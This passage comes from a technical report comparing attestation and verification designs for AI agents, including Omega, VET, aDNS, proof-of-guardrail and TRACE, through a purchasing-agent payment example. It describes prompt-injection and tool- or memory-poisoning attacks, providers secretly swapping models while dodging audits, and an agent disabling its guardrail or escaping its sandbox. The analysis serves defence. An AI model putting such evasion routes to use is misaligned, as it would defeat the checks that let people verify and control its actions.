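On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run PCC in Google's data centres, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. The Google servers running PCC use Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) adds that Google's Titan security chip anchors the hardware's chain of trust.

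The move weakens the objection about Apple's keys, since Intel, NVIDIA and Google control keys in this hardware. It also brings in the physical attacks on Intel's memory encryption. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several defences that bear on these attacks:

- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC, so a forger with a key from some other Intel server should fail the check.
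- Components that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and receives no outside input, so a bug in the software that reads requests is less likely to expose them.

On paper, this design is stronger than one whose verifier accepts any genuine TDX quote, but it is too early to tell how well it works. Apple said in June that it would add the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview, and it doesn't appear to have since announced that the work is complete. Apple also promised an updated security guide and details of the research programme for later in 2026.

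According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google and Apple built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, wherever the servers are.

In its Private AI Compute service, Google gives a workload its credentials only after the node's attestation matches internal reference values. This is also key release, and it can keep altered software out of the service. But an outsider can infer from such a match only that Google approved the software, whereas a match with PCC's log identifies a particular release that researchers can eventually download.

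### Approval by hash, signer or public log

The company has a similar choice when it writes the release policy for sk. It can list the exact measurements that staff have reviewed, accept anything the vendor has signed, or accept anything in the vendor's public log:

| Rule | When version 5 comes out | If an intruder starts version 4 | Who could get a harmful version approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Waits for the company's review | Fails once staff remove m₄ | Whoever can edit the company's list |
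| Signer | Works immediately | Passes unless the policy sets a minimum version | Whoever can use the vendor's signing key or release process |
| Public log | Works once the vendor logs it | Passes unless the policy also checks for withdrawn versions | The vendor, but the log would contain a record |

Exact hashes give the company the most control but require the most work. A signer rule needs very little upkeep, but the harmful Amazon Q release would probably have passed both a signer rule and a log rule.

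An append-only log also keeps every flawed version permanently. A log entry shows that the vendor published a release but not that the release is still safe to run, so a rule that relies on the log needs a minimum version or a list of withdrawn versions.

Smaller companies can use existing public logs. Tinfoil (2025), which hosts AI models in TEEs, has GitHub's servers build its software and records the result in Sigstore, a public log for software signatures. A program on the customer's computer then compares the log entry with the attestation from Tinfoil's server. Tinfoil presents this as a way to stop itself from tampering with the code it ships, since customers can audit past releases. Customers would still have to read the code to find a backdoor in it.

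For an agent that can make €18,400 payments, the company should probably list exact hashes and require a log entry. It would then review each version before use and could check that the vendor published the same version to everyone. A signer rule with a minimum version might be enough for an agent that only drafts emails.

### A key outside the agent's reach

Many agents run on laptops, where the company can't put the whole program in a TEE. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes leaving the agent on the laptop and moving only the key. The design borrows from passkeys, which replace a person's password with a key held in their device. A passkey needs a human gesture each time, so a program can't use one by itself.

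In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs on request, so the model never receives a key. The software that launches the agent reads the destination's address from the live connection, so hidden instructions can't trick the agent into signing in to a fake bank. A person also approves a mandate, a signed statement of which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when the permission expires. The treasurer's mandate might let the purchasing agent pay listed suppliers but require a new approval on the treasurer's phone for any payment above €10,000.

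Ganesan defines four assurance levels, so that a service doesn't have to understand every hardware maker's evidence. For a program like P′, they would mean roughly this:

| Level | Where the key is | What P′ could do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | Copy the key and use it anywhere |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | Request signatures and possibly copy the key |
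| AL2 | In secure hardware such as a TPM, with the agent's software outside it | Request signatures if the authenticator accepts P′ |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent and measures the software that runs it | Nothing, if the policy for releasing the key names only P |

The local form usually reaches AL2. The authenticator runs outside the agent's user account and signs only for processes it launched. Where the operating system allows, it also checks the program's code signature. In the cloud, the authenticator is a companion program or a key service in a TEE. It gets its keys only after the machine's measurements match an expected value, and each credential lasts for one task. When work moves from the laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key under a narrower mandate, so the laptop's key never leaves the laptop's hardware.

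The local form shows why preventing copies of the key is not enough. Suppose the purchasing agent is a Python script on a laptop with a TPM, and an intruder edits the line that copies the supplier's account number. The authenticator launches the script as usual. The process has the right origin, and the Python interpreter still has a valid code signature, so the authenticator passes the altered payment to the TPM for signing. The key never leaves the chip, and the bank receives a valid signature from AL2 hardware. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop systems can't attest which process requested a signature, and that an administrator can defeat the check on the process's origin.

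A counter in each signed request has the same limit. It helps a service detect a cloned key, because two copies of the key will eventually produce numbers out of order. But P′ uses the original key through the original authenticator, so the numbers keep rising.

The treasurer might still notice the wrong account in the approval message, though Ganesan worries that people who receive many such messages will stop reading them. A list of permitted accounts in the mandate would stop the payment even if no one noticed the error.

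The bank also learns less from the level than it would from a measurement. AL3 shows that the software in a TEE was measured, but not which software it was or whether the TEE was TDX, SEV-SNP or AWS's Nitro. The bank would need the underlying evidence to refuse a particular version of P or processors vulnerable to a particular attack.

Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so the paper contains no measurements of speed or ease of use. Ganesan evaluates the design against five real incidents and expects that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. One of those three is the 2025 attack on Nx, a software development tool, in which malicious packages stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. That judgement seems reasonable, since a thief can't collect keys that aren't on the disk. The paper is less convincing about attacks that use the key in place, and it doesn't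 yet include a formal proof of any part of the protocol.

### A domain name tied to attested software

A broker connects software to a key, and the company then has to connect that key to a name. Transparent Attested DNS, or aDNS, makes both connections. DNS translates internet names such as agent.manufacturer.example into network addresses. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft's Azure Research, built a version in which a DNS server accepts a machine under a name only if the machine's evidence meets a published policy for that name.

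For the purchasing agent, it would work as follows:

1. The company publishes a registration policy for agent.manufacturer.example that accepts only P on up-to-date hardware.
2. P starts in a TEE and generates its keys. It obtains evidence that covers the hardware, the code, its configuration, the public keys and the time.
3. P sends the evidence to the aDNS server and proves that it holds the matching private key.
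4. The server checks the evidence against the policy. If it passes, the server publishes the machine's address, evidence and public key under the name.
5. The server requests an ordinary web certificate for P from a certification authority and passes it on.

The server also publishes a record that permits certification authorities to issue certificates for this name only through aDNS. An authority that follows the rules will refuse a request from P′, even if the person making it owns the domain. A bank whose software doesn't support attestation sees a normal certificate and still gets some protection, but it has to trust the certification authorities, DNS and the aDNS server. A bank with aDNS software can check the evidence itself.

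When the vendor releases version 5, the company changes one policy and the name stays the same. The server runs in TEEs and records every policy, attestation and certificate in an append-only ledger. If the company loosened the policy to let P′ in, auditors could find out when. A careless authority could still issue a certificate outside the system, but public certificate logs would make that detectable too.

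Registration took 218 milliseconds for a SEV-SNP machine and 263 for an SGX program with complete evidence. Getting a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, took about 7.5 seconds more. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues also wrote a Firefox extension that checks evidence while the browser connects. The connection took 41 milliseconds with or without the extension, because the check ran during the TLS handshake, which took 40 milliseconds.

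The published evidence doesn't cover later changes to the machine. A company can require machines to re-register regularly, but most TEEs lack a trustworthy clock, so the time has to come from an outside source. A forged quote could also get P′ registered and certified.

aDNS leaves the choice of policy to the owner, and a loose policy can undo much of the benefit. If the policy required only P, a stranger who ran P with agent.manufacturer.example in its configuration might receive a certificate in the company's name. The company would have to include its own order database in the measured configuration, or restrict registration to chips it knows.

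## Attesting an agent built from many parts

A release policy that lists only P's measurement covers only the program. But how the purchasing agent handles an invoice also depends on its language model, its prompt, the tools it calls, its memory of earlier orders and any messages from other agents.

Suppose the vendor supplies P, a research lab publishes the model's weights, and a specialist firm sells an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model better at reading invoices. The company's staff write the prompt. The agent looks up suppliers' bank details in a directory service that another firm runs on its own servers. These five parties can all influence which account receives the €18,400.

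Omega, the research platform described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, is meant to cover all these parts with one set of evidence. Its developers, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, assume that an attacker controls the cloud provider's hypervisor, storage and network. They treat every model, adapter, tool and neighbouring agent as untrusted until it has been measured. After that they assume it behaves as measured and don't try to detect a later compromise. They also exclude physical attacks, so Omega doesn't protect against TEE.fail.

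### Many agents in one confidential virtual machine

Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine would be the simplest design, but each machine took about 18 seconds to start in the developers' tests, and AMD's SEV-SNP allows only about 500 per server. A single measurement of a whole machine image also wouldn't show which party's component had changed.

Omega instead runs many agents in one machine. It separates them with SEV-SNP's privilege levels, which let the most privileged software decide which memory the other levels can access:

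| Level | What runs there | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most privileged) | Trusted monitor | Runs a virtual TPM and sets the other levels' memory permissions |
| 1 | Trusted Agent Platform and orchestrator | Start and measure agents, enforce policies, and control the GPU, storage and network |
| 2 | Agents and the model service | Carry out tasks and generate text |

Each agent runs in a sandbox with its own memory and no direct access to the network. To query the directory or pay a bill, the purchasing agent must go through the platform. The model service holds the weights and adapters separately, so agents can send it text but can't read or alter the weights. If a malicious invoice let an intruder take over the purchasing agent, the intruder still shouldn't be able to change the record of what the platform loaded.

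### Differential attestation

Hashing a large model for every task would be slow. Omega hashes the parts that rarely change once and reuses the results, which its developers call differential attestation:

1. The AMD processor measures the trusted monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. Start-up continues only if their measurements match reference values stored in the monitor.
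2. A user sends a nonce. The platform creates a fresh key pair and requests an AMD report that covers the nonce, the new public key and a hash of the GPU's own report. After checking all this, the user agrees on an encryption key with the platform.
3. The first time someone uses an agent, the platform fetches its parts from a registry, hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
4. The user sends a task, a policy and another nonce n. When the agent finishes, the platform hashes the task, the policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and n in a final report.

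In simplified form, the stored hashes give the agent an identity A, which goes into the report:

A = H(h_program || h_model || h_adapter || h_agent policy)

report = (A, H(task), H(user policy), H(result), n)

The developers used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols, to prove that in this design, if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega platform computed the result with the required components. The proof assumes that attestation by the processor and GPU works correctly and that the connection to the registry is secure.

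The final report arrives with the result, so if the purchasing agent pays the bank during a task, the money is gone before anyone can check the report. The company could avoid this by having the agent return a payment instruction as its result, and sending it to the bank only after checking the report.

### Three changes to the purchasing agent

Suppose three parts of the agent change in one week. On Monday the specialist firm delivers an adapter trained on more invoices. On Tuesday the company's staff edit the prompt, telling the agent to use the directory when an invoice has no account number. On Wednesday the directory firm updates its service, and a bug makes it return the wrong account for the pump supplier.

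The new adapter has a different hash, so A changes. Verifiers that receive the separate hashes can see that only the adapter is new, but those that receive only A can't tell which part changed.

The effect of Tuesday's edit depends on where the company keeps the prompt. In the developers' sample application, the prompt is part of the agent's code, so editing it changes h_program, just as rewriting the payment function would. If the staff instead send the prompt with each task, the edit changes H(task) and A stays the same.

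Wednesday's update changes none of the hashes, because the service keeps the same address and its code runs on a machine that Omega doesn't measure.

| Change | Hash that differs | Does A change? |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter | Adapter | Yes |
| Edited prompt, stored in the program | Program | Yes |
| Edited prompt, sent with the task | Task | No |
| Edited prompt, loaded from the agent's long-term memory | None | No |
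| New code behind the directory's address | None | No |

Omega encrypts an agent's long-term memory and numbers its entries, so the cloud provider can't alter them or restore an old copy without being detected. These protections don't help if the agent itself stored something harmful.

The developers list "tool attestation" as their defence against poisoned tools, and they excluded such attacks from their experiments because they consider them prevented by design. But the protocol has no step that measures a remote tool, and the developers place external services outside the part of the system they trust. Their claim therefore seems too strong for a tool on another firm's server. The directory firm could run its service in a TEE and provide its own evidence, and Wednesday's update would then appear as a new measurement. The same gap exists for a model the company reaches through an outside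 interface.

### Rules on what the agent may do

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that evidence of verified hardware is not enough to govern an agent. They also want evidence of which tools it can use, what data it can access and what limits apply to its behaviour. Omega covers part of this with policies that the platform enforces outside the agent. For the purchasing agent, a policy might be:

allow payment if account ∈ approved list, and amount ≤ €20,000, and payments in this task ≤ 1

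The account list would stop Wednesday's payment even though every hash matches. The final report includes the user policy's hash, so the company could also detect a change to the list.

The developers tested policies against five kinds of attack that plant instructions in the model's context. In one, the planted text tells the agent to add 1,000 to every transfer. They used 20 user prompts and mock tools, and averaged the results over ten runs with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies and never with them. For the transfer attack, the policy asks the user to confirm, so the result depends on the user noticing the wrong amount. The developers wrote each policy for a known attack, so the experiment doesn't show how well policies handle unanticipated attacks.

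Blocking an attack also doesn't guarantee that the agent completes its task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with a policy in place. For a small DeepSeek model, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for a request to the model.

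### Speed, and what the prototype left out

The developers ran Omega on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100. They compared it with running each agent in a container, an ordinary virtual machine or a confidential virtual machine:

| Measure | Against containers | Against ordinary virtual machines | Against confidential virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per agent turn | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5–20% shorter |
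| Start-up time | 3.3 times as long | 65 times faster | 181 times faster |
| Peak memory | 1.54 GiB more | 5.7 times less | 10.6 times less |

The turn times come from running a small Llama model on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites. They exclude the time needed to hash the agent's parts.

The prototype also lacked isolation between privilege levels, so the developers ran all these tests without that or the measured start-up. They timed a switch between levels separately and estimated that isolation would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes, so the speed figures are probably close to those of a complete system. But the tests give no evidence that the isolation works, and an agent that escaped its sandbox in this prototype might have reached the software that measures it.

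### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a system for agents that send requests to other organisations. The system compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with an approved configuration.

In the released software, the company's certification authority can write the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the purchasing agent's identity token. The agent's host then signs a report of what is running and attaches it to each request, and the bank compares the report with the token. The bank would notice if staff swapped the model without approval on an otherwise uncompromised host. But because no special hardware protects the report, an intruder who controlled the host could run P′ and report the approved values.

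Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulation, not with the released software. They tried each attack three times with every combination of five models and five wordings. The configuration check stopped every attempt to replace the model, poison a tool or change the system prompt. Without it, every model replacement succeeded, while the models refused to cooperate in 81% of the tool-poisoning attempts and 27% of the system prompt changes. The replacement model did its job, so its answers gave no sign of the swap.

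The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the check compared exactly the settings the experimenters had changed. The check also ran in the same process as the agent, so the simulation didn't test whether one organisation can verify a report from another. The check identified each tool by its module and function name, so an intruder who rewrote a function but kept its name would probably have gone undetected. The system stopped only about half of prompt injections, with or without the configuration check.

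### Two drafts for describing agents

An Entity Attestation Token is a standard format for attestation claims, but it has none specific to AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes some, including the hash of a model's weights and architecture, the identity of its training data, and the interfaces an agent may call. The proposal, known as EAT-AI, is an individual IETF draft, and its February version expired in August 2026.

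EAT-AI can place one token inside another. For the purchasing agent, the outer token could describe the hardware, with tokens for the TEE, the agent and each model nested inside. A different owner can sign each layer, and a lead verifier can send each layer to a specialist verifier. If any layer fails verification, the lead verifier must reject the whole token unless the relying party's policy allows an exception.

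The layer beneath the agent is supposed to measure the model, so the agent doesn't report on itself. But Messous only recommends tying the claims to hardware. The draft leaves prompts and tools for future work, so the standard claims would reveal Monday's new adapter only if the company listed it as a model or included it in the model's hash. Some claims also describe events that a machine can't measure when it loads a file. For example, a hash can identify a model's weights but can't show what data they were trained on, so the bank would have to trust whoever signed the claim about training data.

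*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026), another individual draft, proposes that an agent use a TPM or TEE to show that it is the one someone enrolled earlier. The agent can send ordinary evidence or a zero-knowledge proof, which can show, for example, that the hash of its configuration matches the enrolled value without revealing the configuration. In a prototype, generating a proof took about 187 milliseconds and checking it took less than 5.

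A message in PTV must contain either evidence or a proof, not both. If the agent sends a proof, the proof itself has to establish that the hash came from trustworthy hardware, and the draft doesn't specify how. A proxy can attest for devices without a TPM, but the proxy's hardware doesn't protect the software on those devices.

Damodaran presents PTV as a way to prove that an agent runs an authorised model, but according to the draft's threat model, PTV does not detect whether the weights have been replaced or fine-tuned after enrolment. Nor does it detect changes in behaviour from prompt injection or from the agent summarising its own context. The draft warns that valid evidence from an agent that has changed in these ways is a "false signal" of continuity. PTV alone therefore can't show the bank that today's payment comes from the model the company approved last month.

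| Design | Who produces the measurement | Does hardware protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | The platform, after an AMD processor measures its trusted monitor | Yes in the design, but the prototype lacked part of the protection |
| ATI | The agent's host, or the shared process in the simulation | No |
| EAT-AI | A layer beneath the agent, such as a TEE | Recommended but not required |
| PTV | The agent's machine or a proxy | Recommended, using a TPM or TEE |

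### When does an edited agent become a new agent?

If the bank used A as the agent's name, correcting a comma in the prompt could create a new agent with no payment history and no permissions. Suppose the staff approve three versions of P, four adapters and ten prompts in a year. These can produce 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 values of A. Approving each part separately takes only 3 + 4 + 10 = 17 reference values, but a verifier would then accept all 120 combinations, including any that nobody has tested. A prompt that works well with one adapter might cause errors with another.

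A hash also gives no indication of how much an edit matters, so somebody still has to read each one.

Measuring less avoids this work but lets much larger changes go undetected. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that measures only a public wrapper program containing a guardrail, which filters the agent's inputs and outputs. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper after the measurement. This keeps the agent's design secret while showing users that the guardrail was in place, but the developer could replace the entire agent without changing the measurement. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which proposes linking hardware evidence to records of an agent's actions, also treats measuring the model as optional, describing it as something to include "ideally".

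Much of the difficulty comes from using one value as both a name and a version number. If the company's certificate provides the name, the bank can keep the agent's history and payment limits under that name while the hashes change. An edit then doesn't create a new agent, but somebody has to decide whether the edited version may still use the name. The company can make this decision differently for each part:

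- The program, model and adapter probably change only a few times a year, so staff can approve exact hashes and test the combination before using it.
- The prompt changes more often and should have its own hash. Someone other than the author should approve it, or the rule wouldn't stop an unreviewed edit like the one to Grok's prompt.
- The payment policy needs the strictest control, because its account list limits the damage from mistakes in the other parts.
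- The company can't approve the directory's code, so it should treat the answers as untrusted and check them against the account list.

These rules would still miss some harmful changes. A badly worded prompt could make the agent order twice as many pumps from the right supplier, and the payment would go to an approved account.

Memory is harder to control than any of these parts. An invoice the agent reads in March might plant a note in its memory that affects a payment in June, even though the program, model, adapter, prompt and policy all stay the same. The company could hash the memory too, but the hash would change whenever the agent stored something new, so nobody could approve its value in advance.

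## Evidence for single answers and actions

A quote shows which software a machine was running when it signed, but not what that software went on to produce. Suppose the vendor of P now hosts the company's purchasing agent, which uses a language model run by another firm. The machine passes attestation at 9:00, and at 9:05 the bank receives an instruction to pay the pump supplier €18,400. The quote doesn't refer to this instruction, so someone on the vendor's staff could have typed it.

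If only P can use the key that signed the instruction, the signature rules this out. But it doesn't show what the model answered or whether a safety filter checked the answer, and an auditor might want to know both a month later. Omega partly addresses this by putting a hash of each result in its final report. VET, proof-of-guardrail and TRACE also produce evidence for single answers or actions, each for a different part of the agent's work.

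### VET and the Agent Identity Document

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, treat the agent's host as the main adversary. The host can swap the model, change its inputs or write answers itself, and they cite posts on X accusing developers of impersonating their own "autonomous" agents for money. VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces. A trace τ lists every step of a task, with the model's output, the tools it called, and what each tool received and returned. VET counts a message m as authentic under this rule:

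m is authentic if some valid trace τ contains m as an output or as the input to a tool

The host publishes an Agent Identity Document (AID) so that others can check a trace. The AID lists the model and each tool, each with an address and a method for verifying answers from that address. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so changing the model version creates a new identifier. For the purchasing agent, the AID would list the model provider's interface and the supplier directory.

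The bank checks a proof for every step and confirms that the steps fit together. This protects it only against attackers who can defeat none of the methods in the AID. If the directory's answers depend on Intel hardware, someone with a stolen Intel attestation key can forge the supplier's account number, however good the proof for the model is.

Grigor and colleagues compare several kinds of proof and estimate how long each takes relative to a call without one:

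| Proof | What the bank has to trust | Time | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE that runs the model or tool | The chip maker and the TEE's software | 1–1.3 times | Models and tools on the host's own machines |
| TEE that relays messages to an outside service | The same, plus the service | About the same | Public data such as prices |
| Web proof | A notary and the service | 2–5 times | Calls that contain secret prompts or API keys |
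| Cryptographic proof of the computation | The mathematics | 100–10,000 times | Very small models |
| Repeating the work on several machines | An honest majority | One run per machine | Small programs that always give the same result |

Cryptographic proofs need the least trust, but they are far too slow for a language model. One system took about 15 seconds to prove a single result from an image-recognition network with only 61,000 parameters.

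### How a web proof works

A recording of an ordinary TLS connection doesn't prove anything to an outsider. Both ends hold the same application keys after the handshake, so the host could write a false answer and encrypt it exactly as the server would have. A web proof prevents this by bringing in a notary, an independent party that shares control of the client's side of the connection:

1. P and the notary together act as the TLS client when P calls the model provider. Neither can complete the connection alone. The provider's server sees a normal client and needs no new software.
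2. P sends its prompt and receives the answer. Only P can read them.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short value that prevents P from changing any part later.
4. P shows the bank the payment instruction from the transcript and hides the API key.
5. The bank checks the notary's signature and the server's identity. It also checks that the request and the answer have the form that the AID prescribes.

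The bank should find out which parts of a prompt the host may hide. A host that could add secret instructions might get a genuine model to recommend almost any account, and the transcript would still be real.

Web proofs also depend on the notary's honesty. An intruder who gets the notary's signing key can forge transcripts. A group of organisations could share the role, or the notary could run in a TEE. In the tests, using a TEE added about 12% to the total time for a 32-message conversation.

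Even with an honest notary, the host can choose which answers to show. It could ask the model ten times and submit only the answer it likes, with a valid proof. VET also has no protection against replay, so the vendor could resubmit last month's payment instruction, and the bank would have to notice that it had already paid the invoice.

### What the trading agent cost in time

Grigor and colleagues measured short calls to five models, with a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte answer. Each later message in a conversation also had to carry everything that came before it:

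| Model | Direct call | First message with a web proof | 32nd message with a web proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.51 times as long | 3.35 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.37 times | 3.67 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.16 times | 1.93 times |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.77 times | 7.89 times |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.77 times | 6.70 times |

The paper describes the overhead as typically below three times the direct call. That holds for first messages, but four of the five models exceeded that figure by the 32nd message. Summarising earlier messages would shorten the transcripts. The purchasing agent can start a new conversation for each invoice, so its delay should stay close to the first-message figures.

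They also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that attaches a proof to each trading decision. It gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a TEE relay. This data is public, so it doesn't matter much if the relay leaks it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides on a trade, and a web proof covers its answer.

Over 20 runs, a decision took 5.80 seconds on average with a web proof for the model call. Using the TEE relay for that call as well reduced the average to 4.20 seconds. Grigor and colleagues still preferred the web proof because the relay would have handled the API key and the prompts in readable form. The extra 1.6 seconds would hardly matter for an invoice, but the team reported no monetary costs and didn't test whether a dishonest host could get a false decision accepted.

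### Which model answered?

VeriTrade's AID names a dated version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The web proof shows that Anthropic's server sent a particular answer to a particular request, but not which model produced it. VET assumes that every outside service behaves as its interface specifies. In the speed tests, the GPT-4o calls went through RedPill, a service that gives access to other companies' models. A notarised transcript of such a call would identify RedPill's server, so the bank would have to trust that RedPill passed the request to GPT-4o.

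A provider might save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed version of the right one. The swap may not be apparent from the answers, as in Nguyen and Husain's simulation. Customers can still look for substitution statistically, and *Proof-of-Guardrail* cites a 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues on auditing commercial interfaces for such swaps.

A simple audit compares the interface with a copy of the model that the company runs itself. Suppose the company finds a question that the genuine model answers "yes" 90% of the time and a cheaper substitute answers "yes" 60% of the time. It sends the question 50 times and raises an alarm if it gets fewer than 40 yeses. For these invented percentages, the binomial distribution gives:

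| What the provider does | Average number of yeses | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the genuine model | 45 | 0.9% |
| Substitutes the cheaper model every time | 30 | 99.8% |
| Substitutes it for a random tenth of requests | 43.5 | 5.3% |
| Substitutes it, but recognises the test question and uses the genuine model | 45 | 0.9% |

The audit almost always catches a provider that replaces the model completely, but usually misses one that substitutes another model only occasionally. Asking more questions would help detect occasional substitution, unless the provider could recognise the test. A compressed version of the genuine model is also hard to detect if it answers "yes" almost as often as the original. The company can't run a reference copy if the provider keeps the model's weights secret.

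Even an excellent audit shows only how the interface behaved during the test, not which model chose the account for the pump payment. To show which model it was, the provider would have to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and produce evidence that covers both the weights and that particular answer.

### A hash of the question and the answer

The public wrapper program in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, which puts a guardrail around a developer's private agent, also ties evidence to single answers. For each request, the wrapper computes

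d = H(x, r)

where x is the user's input and r is the agent's response after the guardrail has checked it. The TEE signs evidence containing d and the wrapper's measurement.

Suppose the vendor keeps the purchasing agent's prompt secret but publishes a guardrail that blocks suspicious payments. The company sends an invoice (x) and receives a payment instruction (r) with the evidence. It hashes both and compares the result with the hash d. If the vendor's staff changed the account number in r after the guardrail approved it, the hashes would differ.

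The system also lets a developer leave out x and sign only H(r). This is riskier, because the vendor could then present a genuine response to a different invoice.

The researchers altered the response in 100 trials, the evidence in 100 and the guardrail's code in 10, and verification failed every time, as it should have. These trials confirm that the software makes the comparisons correctly. They don't test whether someone could get harmful content past an unmodified guardrail.

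#### Delay and hourly cost

The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 on AWS's Nitro Enclaves. One guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other used Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web:

| Step | Without a TEE | With proof-of-guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s |
| Response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s |
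| Fact check by Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s |
| Producing the evidence | – | 0.10 s |
| Checking the evidence | – | 0.005 s |

Running inside the TEE made each step 25% to 38% slower, but the evidence took only about a tenth of a second. The fact-checking agent would be slow even without a TEE.

The hourly price rose much more, by a factor of about 18. The enclave needed an AWS machine that costs $0.192 per hour, while the researchers consider a $0.0104 machine enough to run OpenClaw without an enclave. The difference is mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory. The higher price is still small for an agent that pays invoices of €18,400.

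#### What the proof leaves out

The researchers warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. The guardrail is also public, so a malicious developer can test it privately until they find harmful text that it accepts.

The private agent is a further risk because the TEE doesn't measure it. If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might switch off the guardrail without changing the measurement. The researchers suggest letting developers add only prompts, which can't run as code. The wrapper would still have to be free of exploitable bugs.

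Another gap in the prototype is that Llama Guard 3 didn't run in the enclave. The wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, an outside service. The evidence therefore shows that the approved code requested a safety verdict from OpenRouter, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced it. The researchers leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

### A TRACE record, field by field

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for recording what an agent did and which rules applied. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it had received the specification from OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, also worked on it.

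A gateway called cMCP produces these records. It sits between an agent and its tools and checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to use outside software. The gateway would check the purchasing agent's request to pay €18,400 against the company's rules, then either forward it to the bank or refuse it.

AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), the project's own introduction to version 0.1, includes a sample record for a payments agent. On an AMD server, its fields would have these sources:

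| Field | What the sample contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | The version of the TRACE format | The software that writes the record |
| iat | The time of issue | That software's clock |
| subject | A SPIFFE name for a payments agent | Whoever issues the company's workload identities |
| model | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a hash of its weights | Reported by software |
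| runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | The AMD processor signs the measurement |
| policy | A hash of the rules and the mode "enforce" | The gateway computes the hash, and the processor signs a digest that covers the rules |
| data_class | "Confidential" | A label from the company's own classification |
| tool_transcript | A hash of the call log and a count of three calls | The gateway's log |
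| build_provenance | The service that built the software, and a hash | The build service |
| appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | The verifier |
| transparency | A link to an entry in a public registry | The registry |
| cnf | The public key for checking the record's signature | The gateway, which keeps the private key in the TEE |

The processor therefore signs only a small part of this information. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) explains that the gateway hashes its code, rules and settings before it accepts any calls. On SEV-SNP and TDX, the digest goes into the report data.

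An earlier release, *cMCP* (2026), described the rules as measured before any code ran. The newer description is more accurate, because the gateway has to be running to compute the digest. The bank can rely on the digest only if the launch measurement shows that the gateway was unmodified, because a modified gateway could follow one set of rules and report the hash of another.

The gateway signs the finished record with its own key. If the gateway is intact, this signature shows that nobody has changed the record since, but some fields may already have been false when the gateway signed it.

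For example, a customer's gateway can't hash Claude's weights to fill in the model field, because Anthropic doesn't publish them. Anthropic would have to supply the correct hash, and the customer's hardware couldn't confirm that Anthropic used those weights for a particular answer.

The sample's time of issue has a similar problem. It converts to 23 June 2025, which is earlier than the dates on the model version (October 2025) and the registry link (23 June 2026). This is probably a mistake in the example, but it shows that a correctly formatted record can contain a wrong date, so a verifier shouldn't rely on this field alone to check freshness.

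#### The record of the pump payment

Each call adds an entry to a log, which the gateway protects with a chain of hashes like the one in a TDX register. In the newer version of cMCP, the record lists the tool's name, the class of data and the decision for each call. For the pump invoice, it might show that the agent called the bank's payment tool and that the rules allowed the call. An auditor would need more than this list to check the account number.

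The log covers only calls that go through the gateway. If the agent could also reach the bank directly, a log of three calls wouldn't show that it had taken only three actions. For the log to be complete, the company has to block every other route, and cMCP's sandbox for confining agents is still experimental.

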